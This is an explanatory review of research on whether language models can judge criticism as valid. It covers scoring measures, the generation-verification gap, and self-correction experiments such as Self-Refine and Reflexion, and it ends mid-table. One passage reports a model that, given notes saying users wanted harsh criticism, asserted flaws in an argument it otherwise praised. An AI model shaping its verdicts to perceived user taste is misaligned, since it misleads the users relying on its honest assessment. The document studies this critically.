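# Can language models tell valid criticism from nonsense, and how much does the human in the loop supply?

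## What counts as a valid objection, and how judgement of it is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write answers, proofs and computer code. They can also criticise such work, including their own, and programmers, scientists and conference organisers now use them as reviewers. A model can nearly always produce a criticism of a piece of work. It is harder to establish whether it can tell a sound criticism from an empty one, because the person using it usually does some of the sorting.

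In a made-up example, a user borrows £10,000 for three years at 6% a year, with monthly compounding and no repayments until the end, and asks a model how much interest will build up. The model answers £11,910. When the user asks it to criticise that answer, it lists five objections: it compounded yearly instead of monthly, gave the whole debt instead of the interest, failed to divide the rate by 365, multiplied wrongly in the last step, and left out inflation. The user, who has the loan agreement on the desk, tells the model to fix the compounding and give only the interest, and ignores the other objections. The model then gives the correct answer, £1,967.

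In this exchange, the model named both of its real mistakes, which is worth something, but it listed them with three faults that did not exist, and the user identified the real ones. We can't tell from the exchange whether the model would have picked the same two. Testing this would mean asking it to mark each of the five objections as valid or not before the user hinted at the answer.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that the model produces guesses and a person who knows which are right steers it, often without meaning to. He compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of the people who questioned it. This possibility needs to be ruled out in each case, but it does not show that the model had no judgement of its own.

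### Raising, judging and changing

Here, an objection is one criticism of one specific point in an answer, proof, program or paper. It is valid if the alleged fault exists. The loan exchange needed a critic to raise objections, a judge to decide which were valid, and somebody to change the answer only where an objection was valid. A system can be good at one of these jobs and poor at the others.

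Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI on separate tasks. In one, the model received a question and an answer and wrote a criticism. In another, it also received a criticism and had to answer yes or no to whether that criticism was valid and helpful. In a further task, it wrote a new answer in light of the criticism. The researchers forced the model to criticise even perfect answers, and the yes-or-no task could filter out bad criticisms afterwards. In this set-up, the fact that a model raised an objection is little evidence that it would judge the objection valid.

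Much other work divides the task differently. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits self-correction into noticing that an answer contains an error, locating it, and correcting it. *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) scores critique by whether the model correctly classifies a whole answer as right or wrong, but a model can do this and still give bad reasons. For *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), people read critiques from that benchmark. Of all the critiques, 81.3% gave the right verdict on the answer, but 26.0% gave the right verdict and were still of low quality, so roughly a third of the critiques with the right verdict were poor.

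Tang and colleagues' remedy is to score a critique by whether the corrected answer that follows it is right. They acknowledge that a model can ignore its critique and solve the problem from scratch. They adjusted the instructions and added a check to discourage this, but a correct final answer still doesn't show that every objection before it was valid.

When a model revises work, it may fail to fix a real fault or spoil a passage that was fine. A study that counts only repaired answers will miss the spoiled ones.

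### Where a person supplies the judgement unnoticed

The user in the loan example kept some objections and dropped others, which is the most visible way of helping. There are quieter ones.

A person can supply judgement by choosing when to ask the model again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, point to experiments that stopped asking once the model's answer matched the answer key. Under that rule a correct answer can never become a wrong one, so the score can only stay level or rise. Random guessing would also raise it. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 five-option questions right, and someone replaces each of the 25 wrong answers with a random pick from the other four options. About six of those picks will be correct, raising the score to about 81 without any judgement by a model.

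People without an answer key do something similar when they stop as soon as an answer looks right. Their idea of the right answer may be rough, but it is still information, and they use it to choose the final draft. Selective reporting can also make a method look more reliable than it is. If twenty people try the same trick, each with a one-in-five chance of success, about four will succeed. If only those four publish their exchanges, readers won't see any of the failures.

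The wording of the request can also convey the human's judgement. Kambhampati asks whether the follow-up prompts in any such exchange add knowledge about the problem or merely urge the model to try again. A user who asks "Are you sure about the compounding?" has already told the model where the fault is. Huang and colleagues found a related flaw in some published studies, which described the task more fully when asking for a revision than they had in the original request.

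Wording also affects how many objections a model raises. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a model without saved notes on its user praised a business argument for rejecting a false choice, and in none of ten runs did it assert a flaw there. The researchers then gave it notes from earlier conversations in which users had wanted harsh criticism. With each of ten such notes, it asserted a flaw, and in one case it called the move it had praised a straw man. The researchers chose this example to illustrate over-criticism, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. A user who saw only the harsh response could not have known that the model had praised the same argument without the notes.

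It is still reasonable to put a person in the loop. Kambhampati himself recommends an outside check, meaning a source of truth independent of the model, such as a program that verifies plans. An answer key, a test suite or an expert can also serve as the check. It is a mistake, though, to credit the model with what the check contributed.

### Valid, important, well evidenced

A valid objection can be unimportant, as when a reviewer spots a misspelt name in a flawed experiment. It can also be badly supported. A reviewer who writes "there is a gap somewhere in step 4" may be right by luck. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, therefore had scientists rate the correctness of each criticism first, then the significance of the correct ones, and then the evidence for those that were also at least marginally significant.

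Validity takes some work to define where no answer key exists. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 criticisms of positions in philosophy, politics and similar fields, and rated each separately for centrality (how central the attacked point is to the position), strength, correctness and clarity, among other things. One of the positions claims to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection says that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". The raters gave it full marks for centrality but between 0 and 0.2 for correctness, since that premise only reports a belief. Another objection, which got full marks for both, says that the "ought" comes in with the premise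 that all her beliefs are true. The two objections share an opening sentence and reach the same conclusion, but only the second blames the right premise.

A criticism of approval voting, in which voters may back as many candidates as they like, shows the opposite pattern. Four raters scored its correctness at 0.96 or above but its centrality at 0.5 or below, and none gave it more than 0.35 overall. The exact scores should be treated with caution, because Emery Cooper rated nearly every criticism in the collection and many have no second rater. Scoring correctness and centrality separately is still useful, because a single overall score would not distinguish a true but peripheral objection from a mediocre one.

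Mathematics and programming allow a stricter definition. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires a criticism to come with a witness, an object that a checker can inspect by itself, such as a counterexample or a failing test. A checker with a limited budget of effort then returns one of three results: upheld, rejected or unresolved. A criticism counts as valid if the checker upholds it within the budget. The paper requires that the checker never uphold a bad witness, so an upheld criticism does point to a real fault, but a real fault may take more effort to confirm than the budget allows. In practice many studies have to use a stand-in of this kind for validity, and "invalid" in their tables can mean only that the people hired to check a criticism did not confirm it in the time they had.

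Marro and colleagues also distinguish objections that an answer is wrong from objections that the question is ill-posed. If a checker agrees that the question is ill-posed, they discard it and neither side scores.

### The measures

Suppose someone already knows which objections in a set are valid, and a judge accepts or rejects each one. Let A be the number of valid objections accepted, B the invalid ones accepted, C the valid ones rejected, D the invalid ones rejected, and N the total.

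The base rate is the share of all objections that are valid, (A + C)/N. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, (A + D)/N. Precision is the share of accepted objections that are valid, A/(A + B), and recall is the share of valid objections that the judge accepts, A/(A + C).

Precision and recall have slightly different meanings for a critic. Its precision is the share of its objections that are valid. Its recall is the share of the work's real faults that it finds, which nobody can compute without a full list of those faults. A critic's precision is also the base rate of valid objections for the next judge, which was two in five in the loan example.

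A critique's score depends on what is counted. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) breaks a critique into its smallest claims and checks each one. In its worked example, a critique wrongly calls an answer correct but still gets a precision of 5/7, because most of its other claims are true.

A false alarm is an objection to something that is in fact correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that draw an objection; for a judge, the matching figure is B/(B + D), the share of invalid objections it accepts. A test needs sound items to measure this rate. If it contained only faulty work, a critic that objected to everything would get a perfect score. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice false premises in requests for recommendations, therefore includes 400 pairs of requests that differ only in the planted fault. Across eleven models, 2,176 of 4,400 responses to the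 faulty versions caught the fault, and 24 of 4,400 responses to the sound versions raised a false alarm, so the models missed about half the faults but were not objecting at random. Sound items take work to find. *MMPCBench* (2026), a similar test with images, started from published questions, found that some supposedly correct ones had defects, and kept 639 pairs after filtering. Without the filter, some valid objections would have been counted as false alarms.

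A judge's accuracy depends on the share of objections that are valid, so it can be a poor measure of whether the judge can tell valid objections from invalid ones. If 85 of 100 objections are valid, a judge that accepts all 100 is 85% accurate but has shown no ability to tell them apart. Suppose instead that 300 of 1,000 objections are valid, and a judge accepts 90% of the valid ones and 40% of the invalid ones. It accepts 270 valid objections and 280 invalid ones, so its precision is 49%. Its accuracy is 69%, one point below what it would get by rejecting everything, even though it can clearly tell the two kinds apart to some degree.

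Balanced accuracy deals with this by averaging the acceptance rate for valid objections and the rejection rate for invalid ones:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [A/(A + C) + D/(B + D)]

A judge that accepts everything, or tosses a coin, gets a balanced accuracy of about 50% whatever the base rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure for choosing between model judges, because precision and plain accuracy shift with the mix of cases even when the judge does not change. However, the paper's purpose is to compare how often different models misbehave, and someone who must investigate every accepted objection by hand could reasonably choose differently. In one of the paper's examples, the judge with the better balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75) has the worse precision (0.32 against 0.41).

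Often nobody knows the truth, and researchers can only report how far two raters agree. Two raters who both say "valid" nearly all the time will agree a lot by accident, so chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that one would expect anyway. With p for the observed agreement and e for the expected agreement, both common measures have the form (p − e)/(1 − e). They differ in e, as Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, set out:

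- Cohen's kappa: e = [(A + B)(A + C) + (C + D)(B + D)]/N², the agreement of two raters who keep their own acceptance rates but accept at random.
- Gwet's AC1: e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' acceptance rates.

Kappa can fall very low when one outcome dominates. In one study, two clinicians agreed on whether a rare diagnosis applied to 17 of 19 patients (89%), yet kappa was 0.441 and AC1 was 0.870. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this problem tends to arise when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases, and AC1 is then more suitable. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 do not share a scale, so the usual labels for kappa values ("moderate", "substantial") do not apply to AC1.

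AC1 has its own drawback for measuring who can spot nonsense, which appears when one treats the known truth as the second rater. The table applies the formulas to the two hypothetical judges, then to the selective judge on a set with the higher base rate.

| | Accepts everything, 85% valid | Selective judge, 30% valid | Same selective judge, 85% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 69% | 85.5% |
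| Precision | 85% | 49% | 93% |
| Recall | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

On the sets where 85% of objections are valid, a judge with some discernment has nearly the same accuracy as a judge with none, and a slightly lower AC1. A high AC1 on a set of mostly valid objections is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise an invalid one. Collot and colleagues argue more generally that agreement measures describe consistency between raters, and that judgements should be scored against the truth where it is known.

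### What each kind of study can show

Theoretical work can say under what assumptions checking is easier than producing. Whether a particular model meets those assumptions is a matter for experiment.

In self-critique experiments, a model criticises its own earlier output without outside information about whether it is right. These experiments come close to isolating the model's own judgement only under the conditions described in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The same model must do every step with the same information, and its first answer must be the best it can give. If the first prompt was careless, an improvement may only show that the second was better. Most of these experiments record the answer before and after, so a model that misjudges its answer can look the same as one that judges it correctly but fails to repair it.

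An experimenter who plays the objecting user can vary the objection while keeping the answer fixed. If some of the objections are valid and some are not, the experimenter can see whether a model gives way to good reasons or just to pressure.

Expert ratings of machine-written reviews measure a critic's precision on real work. They are a poor measure of recall, because no one has a complete list of a paper's faults, and they don't measure whether the model could have told its own valid objections from its invalid ones. To test that, researchers have to give a model objections that experts have already rated and compare its verdicts with the experts'.

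Studies of people who work with model-generated criticism measure the combined performance of person and model. To separate their contributions, these studies need a comparison with the person alone and, ideally, with the model alone. Records from conferences, bug trackers and mathematics have the real base rates that laboratory sets lack, but someone has usually filtered out some objections before anyone counts them, and the discarded ones are seldom recorded.

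## Why checking an answer might be easier than producing it, and why it might not

Filling in a hard sudoku can take an hour of trial and error, but checking a finished grid takes a few minutes because you only need to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Many other problems also take longer to solve than to check. Computer scientists call a problem NP if a program can check a proposed solution quickly, and nobody knows a quick way to solve the hardest NP problems. One example is graph colouring, which involves colouring the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take a long search, but a program can check one by comparing the two ends of every link.

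The case for self-critique starts from the idea that checking an answer takes less skill than producing one. If so, a model might recognise a mistake that it could not avoid making. Kamoi and colleagues say the simplest self-correction methods are based on this hypothesis.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce it depends on what the answer contains, though. A completed grid contains everything needed to check it, but checking a bare figure such as £1,967 means redoing the calculation. A claim that a puzzle has no solution can be as hard to check as it was to reach. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect a model to critique its own timetable well than its own one-word verdict.

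### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn the idea into a quantity. One model, the generator G, produces many answers to each question. A verifier V, which may be the same model, scores them, and a weighting rule makes the high-scoring answers count for more. The simplest rule keeps answers above a threshold and discards the rest. If J is the average true score of a set of answers, then

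gap(G, V) = J(G's answers, reweighted by V) − J(G's answers).

Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and gets it right 60 times. It then checks the answers and keeps 50, of which 40 are right. The gap is 80% minus 60%, or 20 percentage points. For a single question with right-or-wrong answers, the gap is the verifier's precision minus the base rate of right answers.

The gap is zero if the generator gives the same answer every time, because there is nothing to choose between. It is also zero if the verifier's scores are unrelated to correctness, for example when it approves every answer. It is positive when the weights correlate positively with the true scores, and negative when the verifier tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones. A nearly perfect generator leaves little room for improvement, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement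 on each question by the maximum possible improvement.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in 2024 models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the pattern matters more than the figures. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly every method of checking, although some of their answers were right. On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every model size. They had expected this, reasoning that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so checking adds little.

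The sudoku result is more surprising. On 288 small puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 solved 2.1% and gained nothing by checking. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8%, and 25.8% of the answers it kept after checking were right. Checking was equally easy in principle for both, but only the larger model benefited from it. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data included plenty of checked mathematics but little checked sudoku.

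In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a substance that cures a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models learned to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the right one. The gap usually closed with more exposure. A gap near zero on trivia may therefore mean that a model has seen a fact too rarely to do either task, or often enough to do both.

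Davidson and colleagues also found that when they changed a fact in the training data, the models began to give the new answer but kept accepting the old one as well, which is a problem for a model acting as a critic. In the main tests, the researchers supplied the wrong answers, and a model may find those easier to reject than its own mistakes.

### The reply from approximate retrieval

Kambhampati argues that we can't infer a model's abilities from the difficulty of a problem. In his account, a language model rebuilds likely text word by word from patterns in its training data, which he calls approximate retrieval. A conventional sudoku program searches for a solution, so its work depends on the length of the search. A model that retrieves a plausible grid does so without searching, and when asked to check the grid, it retrieves a plausible verdict. If he is right, the complexity of solving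 and checking is a poor guide to which one the model will do better.

His research group had already made this argument in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023). Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) state it conditionally in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, writing that complexity should be irrelevant to the extent that models are doing approximate retrieval.

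Kambhampati's evidence for the retrieval account comes from planning problems in which his group disguised the names of actions and objects. The logic stayed the same and ordinary planning software still solved the problems easily, but GPT-4's performance fell sharply. He also explains why people might overrate machine criticism. Nobody can write a program that checks an essay, so a model's criticism of one is hard to refute and easily passes for competent.

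If he is right, there is one less reason to expect checking to be easier. It might still be easier, because retrieval itself might favour it. The models learned to recognise the invented facts before they could recall them, even though these facts required no search. Davidson and colleagues point out that a true-or-false verdict is a choice among very few words, whereas an answer requires getting a whole sequence of words right.

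Some newer results also fit the complexity argument fairly well. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models satisfiability problems, where the task is to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. These problems are hard to solve but easy to check. After reviewing their own answers, Mistral Large went from 35% to 65% correct and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. Across a separate collection of reasoning tasks, average gains tended to be larger where solutions were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), though other language models rated how easy the solutions were to verify. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with a plain second attempt, so the extra try may account for part of the gains.

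Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, based on information theory, in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. They argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own, because it produced that answer from the question and has learned nothing since. But a person who checks a sum has no new information either. The numbers already determine the total, and working it out still takes effort. In their own experiment, people who reconsidered their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions improved from 83% to 88% on average without any new information, while the five models hardly changed. A lack of information therefore can't be the whole reason the models failed to improve.

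### Errors that author and critic share

Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year, so it says that 1900 had 366 days. When it checks this answer, it applies the same rule and approves it. The model can't catch this error by checking, though it might well catch a slip of arithmetic elsewhere.

Misconceptions matter most to anyone who relies on self-critique, because it rarely catches them. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 60 from slips and 40 from misconceptions, and on review catches 80% of the slips and 5% of the misconceptions. It catches half the errors overall, but 38 of the 50 that remain are misconceptions, so their share has risen from 40% to 76%. Asking the model to check again will do little to remove them.

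There is evidence of this mechanism when one model grades another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

### Fresh context, another model, or a tool

The easiest remedy is to start a new conversation and show the model the work without the reasoning that led to it. This may help if the model is only continuing in the direction of its earlier text. Tao and colleagues found that models revised answers from other models more often than their own, and that this difference was larger than in people. But the extra changes were less consistent, so a model that objects more readily is not necessarily better at it. A new conversation also doesn't correct the false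 leap-year rule. In most of the planning and puzzle experiments by Stechly and colleagues, accuracy fell even though GPT-4 checked its answers in separate queries.

A different model is less likely to share the misconception. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator; larger generators' remaining errors were harder to detect. But advice from a weaker model can do harm. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), a Llama model solved 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing worked solutions from a less accurate Mistral model. It corrected 32 answers but got 114 wrong that it had previously solved correctly. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 and got 10 wrong that it had previously solved correctly. The models saw complete solutions rather than objections, but the same risk arises whenever a weaker model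 reviews a stronger one.

Judges from different providers can also make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider, and that greater accuracy did not necessarily make errors more independent. By contrast, *Correlated Errors* found a stronger same-provider effect, though the two papers measured different tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated grader and found that they went wrong in the same places. The data could not separate the possible causes, one of which is disagreement among the human raters. If that is the cause, some of the shared "errors" may not be errors.

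Tools are the strongest answer to both Kambhampati's argument and the shared-error argument. A program that checks a sudoku shares none of the model's misconceptions, and it actually performs the easy computation that the complexity argument describes. Kambhampati recommends this kind of outside check, and Kamoi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that self-correction works well where reliable outside feedback is available.

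The reliability of the tests matters because models often write them too. In one programming problem in *ExeCRE* (2026), a model's first solution passed both the public and the hidden tests but failed a test derived from unreliable reference code. A correction step that relied on such a test would have searched for a fault in a correct program.

### When self-critique raises accuracy

Whether checking is easier than producing does not settle whether self-critique helps. That also depends on what happens to answers that were right to begin with. Let

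- p be the share of first answers that are right,
- h the chance that the model flags a wrong answer,
- r the chance that it repairs a wrong answer it has flagged,
- f the chance that it flags a right answer,
- d the chance that it spoils a right answer it has flagged.

Wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, and the model flags and repairs a share hr of them, which adds (1 − p)hr to its accuracy. It flags and spoils a share fd of the right ones, which costs pfd. So

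new accuracy = p + (1 − p)hr − pfd,

and self-critique helps only if (1 − p)hr is greater than pfd. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived an earlier form of this, with a single rate for keeping right answers and another for correcting wrong ones. Reitich gives the same accounting as a correction rate (here hr) and a corruption rate (here fd).

Suppose p = 0.8, h = 0.6, r = 0.5, f = 0.2 and d = 0.8. Of 1,000 first answers, 800 are right and 200 wrong. The model flags 120 of the wrong answers and repairs 60. It also flags 160 of the right ones and spoils 128. That leaves 732 right answers, so accuracy drops from 0.8 to 0.732, even though the model can partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It flags wrong answers at three times the rate of right ones, and its balanced accuracy as a judge of its own answers is 70%.

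If a selector then vetoes every false alarm and lets the other flags through, the 60 repairs remain, the 128 losses vanish, and accuracy rises from 0.732 to 0.86. The selector supplied all of that 0.128 gain. Somebody who saw only the first and last drafts would find an improvement of six points and might credit the model's self-critique, which on its own would have lowered accuracy by nearly seven points.

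The selector does not need to be perfect. In this example, it can bring accuracy back to 0.8 by vetoing a little over half of the false alarms, provided it lets every valid flag through. Vetoing half of all flags at random brings accuracy only to 0.766, because it halves the repairs along with the damage.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports a real case with similar figures. On yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it always revised. Accuracy rose to 86.0% when a small program decided whether to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. The program had learned from questions with known answers. Zhang calls the result exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that the evaluation was independent of the training. On another task, the same approach blocked revisions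 that would have raised a different model's accuracy from 56% to 84%.

An answer key is a more powerful selector. Reitich points to an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 started with 191 right answers out of 200. It fell to 183 when it revised its answers without help, but rose to 195 when it revised only those the key marked wrong. The key ruled out false alarms and also identified every error.

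### Why a strong model has more to lose

A model with higher initial accuracy has more right answers that could be made wrong and fewer wrong ones that could be corrected. In the table, only the initial accuracy changes, while h, r, f and d stay at their illustrative values.

| Initial accuracy | After self-critique alone | With a selector who vetoes every false alarm | Selector's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
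| 0.50 | 0.570 | 0.650 | 0.080 |
| 0.80 | 0.732 | 0.860 | 0.128 |
| 0.95 | 0.813 | 0.965 | 0.152 |

To break even, a model with accuracy p needs a correction rate p/(1 − p) times its corruption rate. Reitich notes that this multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

Stronger models may raise fewer false alarms, so the figures in the table are not a forecast. But stronger models also have fewer errors to repair, so checking helps them only if the share of right answers they spoil falls fast enough. In Yang and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, Llama3-8B spoiled 8.3% of its right answers and GPT-4 Turbo only 3.2%, yet Llama's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo also repaired a smaller share of its errors, but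 even at Llama's repair rate its accuracy would have fallen slightly. A strong model can still gain, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did in Stav and colleagues' satisfiability test, where it started at 97%, spoiled nothing and reached 100%.

In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science problems, self-correction by five models improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Scores fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had objected to a fault that did not exist.

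### What the formula leaves out

The split into flagging and repairing assumes that a model changes only the answers it has flagged, which isn't always true. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, one model detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while another detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The second must have corrected many errors that it had not detected when asked. The accounting still holds if hr and fd are each measured as a single rate, but then we can't tell how much of a gain came from judgement.

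Changes that make a model revise more errors also tend to make it revise more correct work. When Yang and colleagues' prompt urged Llama3-8B to look for mistakes, the average share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 29% to 49%, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 91% to 68%. Training can have a similar but milder effect. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks the word "Wait", which often introduces a revision in a model's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, "Wait" followed 73.7% of passages with a planted error, up from 47.1%, and 25.4% of passages without one, up from 19.9%.

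*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if each question's correction and corruption rates stay fixed, accuracy settles at a limit over repeated rounds. If the illustrative numbers apply to every question, that limit is hr/(hr + fd), or about 0.65, whatever the model's initial accuracy. A model that began at 0.8 would lose accuracy with every round.

Some measured changes have nothing to do with reasoning. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), revision appeared to lower scores under prompts that tended to cut answers short, but appeared to raise them once the prompts were repaired. Nearly all of that difference came from whether the scoring program could read the answer.

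Finally, the formula counts answers rather than the objections a reviewer raises to them. A flag on a wrong answer counts towards h even if the objection behind it is invalid. A long proof or scientific paper may also contain several faults. A selector then has to decide which objections to accept as well as whether to revise, as the user with the loan agreement did, so the selector may contribute more than the formula measures.

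## Experiments in which models criticise their own answers

Only experiments can show how often a model objects to its own right answers and how often it fails to notice its wrong ones. The best-known early experiments, from 2023, mostly compared scores before and after revision, and the gains looked large. Other researchers then investigated where the gains came from.

### Two loops from 2023

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used successive prompts to have one model write a draft, give feedback on it, and write a better version using that feedback. The model received no outside information about whether a draft was good. In later rounds, the prompt also included every earlier draft and the feedback on it. The loop stopped after a set number of rounds, four at most, or when the feedback contained a stop signal such as a high enough score.

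The prompts included examples of feedback that pointed to a specific passage and proposed a specific change. In one exchange, a program added the numbers from 1 to N one by one. The feedback called this slow and suggested the formula N(N+1)/2, which the next version used.

Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. The largest gains came on tasks without a single right answer, such as dialogue, where the preference score for GPT-4's replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On school mathematics, the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good, though about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it approved at least about three quarters of its mistakes. When an outside source pointed out the wrong answers, the gain exceeded five points.

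In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model made a complete attempt at a task, and an evaluator accepted or rejected the attempt. After a rejection, the model wrote a short note on what had gone wrong and what to do differently, then started again with up to three of these notes in its context. The loop was meant to run until the evaluator accepted an attempt.

The evaluator depended on the task. For questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, it checked the model's answers against an answer key. After each attempt, the model learned whether its answer was correct but did not see the right answer, and its accuracy rose by 20 points. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the game signalled success. A hand-written rule started a new attempt when the model kept repeating an action with the same result or had taken more than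 30 actions. With this rule, the model completed 130 of 134 chores. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests, and a computer ran them.

The model's mistakes on HotpotQA were identified using the answer key, so the result can't show that the model recognised them itself. It does suggest that the notes were useful once the model knew it had failed, because without them, further attempts solved none of the questions it had first got wrong.

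Programming comes closer to self-criticism, since the model wrote the tests itself. GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but its tests were unreliable. Across two problem sets in two languages, between 37% and 59% of the programs that failed the tests were correct. On MBPP, the other Python set, 16% of the programs that passed were wrong, and the final score fell from 80% to 77%.

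Shinn and colleagues also ran their method without tests on 50 hard Rust programming problems, so the model had to judge its programs by reading them. It solved 26, compared with 30 on a single attempt and 34 with the full method. Differences of four problems are weak evidence, but together with the mathematics results they suggest that these models were better at using feedback on whether an answer was right than at judging that for themselves.

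### The same loop without the answer key

Huang and colleagues tested this by having a model answer a question, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. They ran this loop with and without the answer key. With the key, the loop ended as soon as an answer was right. Without it, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After revision, with key | After two rounds, without key |
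|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. The gains with the key can be less impressive than they look. The common-sense questions have five options, so random guessing with two more tries and no repeated options would, on average, correct half of the missed questions. That would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by criticising itself. It would have raised GPT-4's score to 91%, well above the 85.5% it actually reached. GPT-4 often kept its first answer, which wasted a try when that answer was wrong.

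The wording of the request explains some of the lost accuracy in the last column. On the mathematics problems, the prompt was "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. On the common-sense questions, Huang and colleagues suspect that the request for a review pushed GPT-3.5 towards another plausible-looking option. They tried more neutral wordings on two other models. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on mathematics and from 84.0% to 83.5% on common sense, a loss of one question in each sample of 200. With the same wording, Llama-2 still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on mathematics. A neutral request therefore prevented most of the loss for the stronger model, but none of the wordings raised either model's accuracy.

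Huang and colleagues also traced one of Self-Refine's larger gains to a weak first prompt. The task was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that the passage had to contain all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing words. In their rerun, revision raised the share of the words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement into the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the words in its first answer, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

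Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, repeated the same task and found that revised passages simply grew longer, often without addressing the previous feedback. When asked to compare earlier and later drafts on five of the Self-Refine tasks, the models preferred the later draft between 46.5% and 58.7% of the time, depending on the task, so they barely favoured their own revisions.

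Still, feedback improved some results in Self-Refine. When the task was to turn a negative review positive or the reverse, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback and 0 with none. A model can therefore make useful suggestions about tone even if it can't reliably find a mistake in a calculation.

### More answers for the same cost

One round of self-correction takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five, so comparing it with a single answer is unfair. The same number of calls could instead produce several independent answers, without any criticism, and the most common one would be the final answer. Researchers call this self-consistency.

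Huang and colleagues used it to test a method called multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With three copies of GPT-3.5 on the school mathematics problems, the results were:

| Number of answers | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
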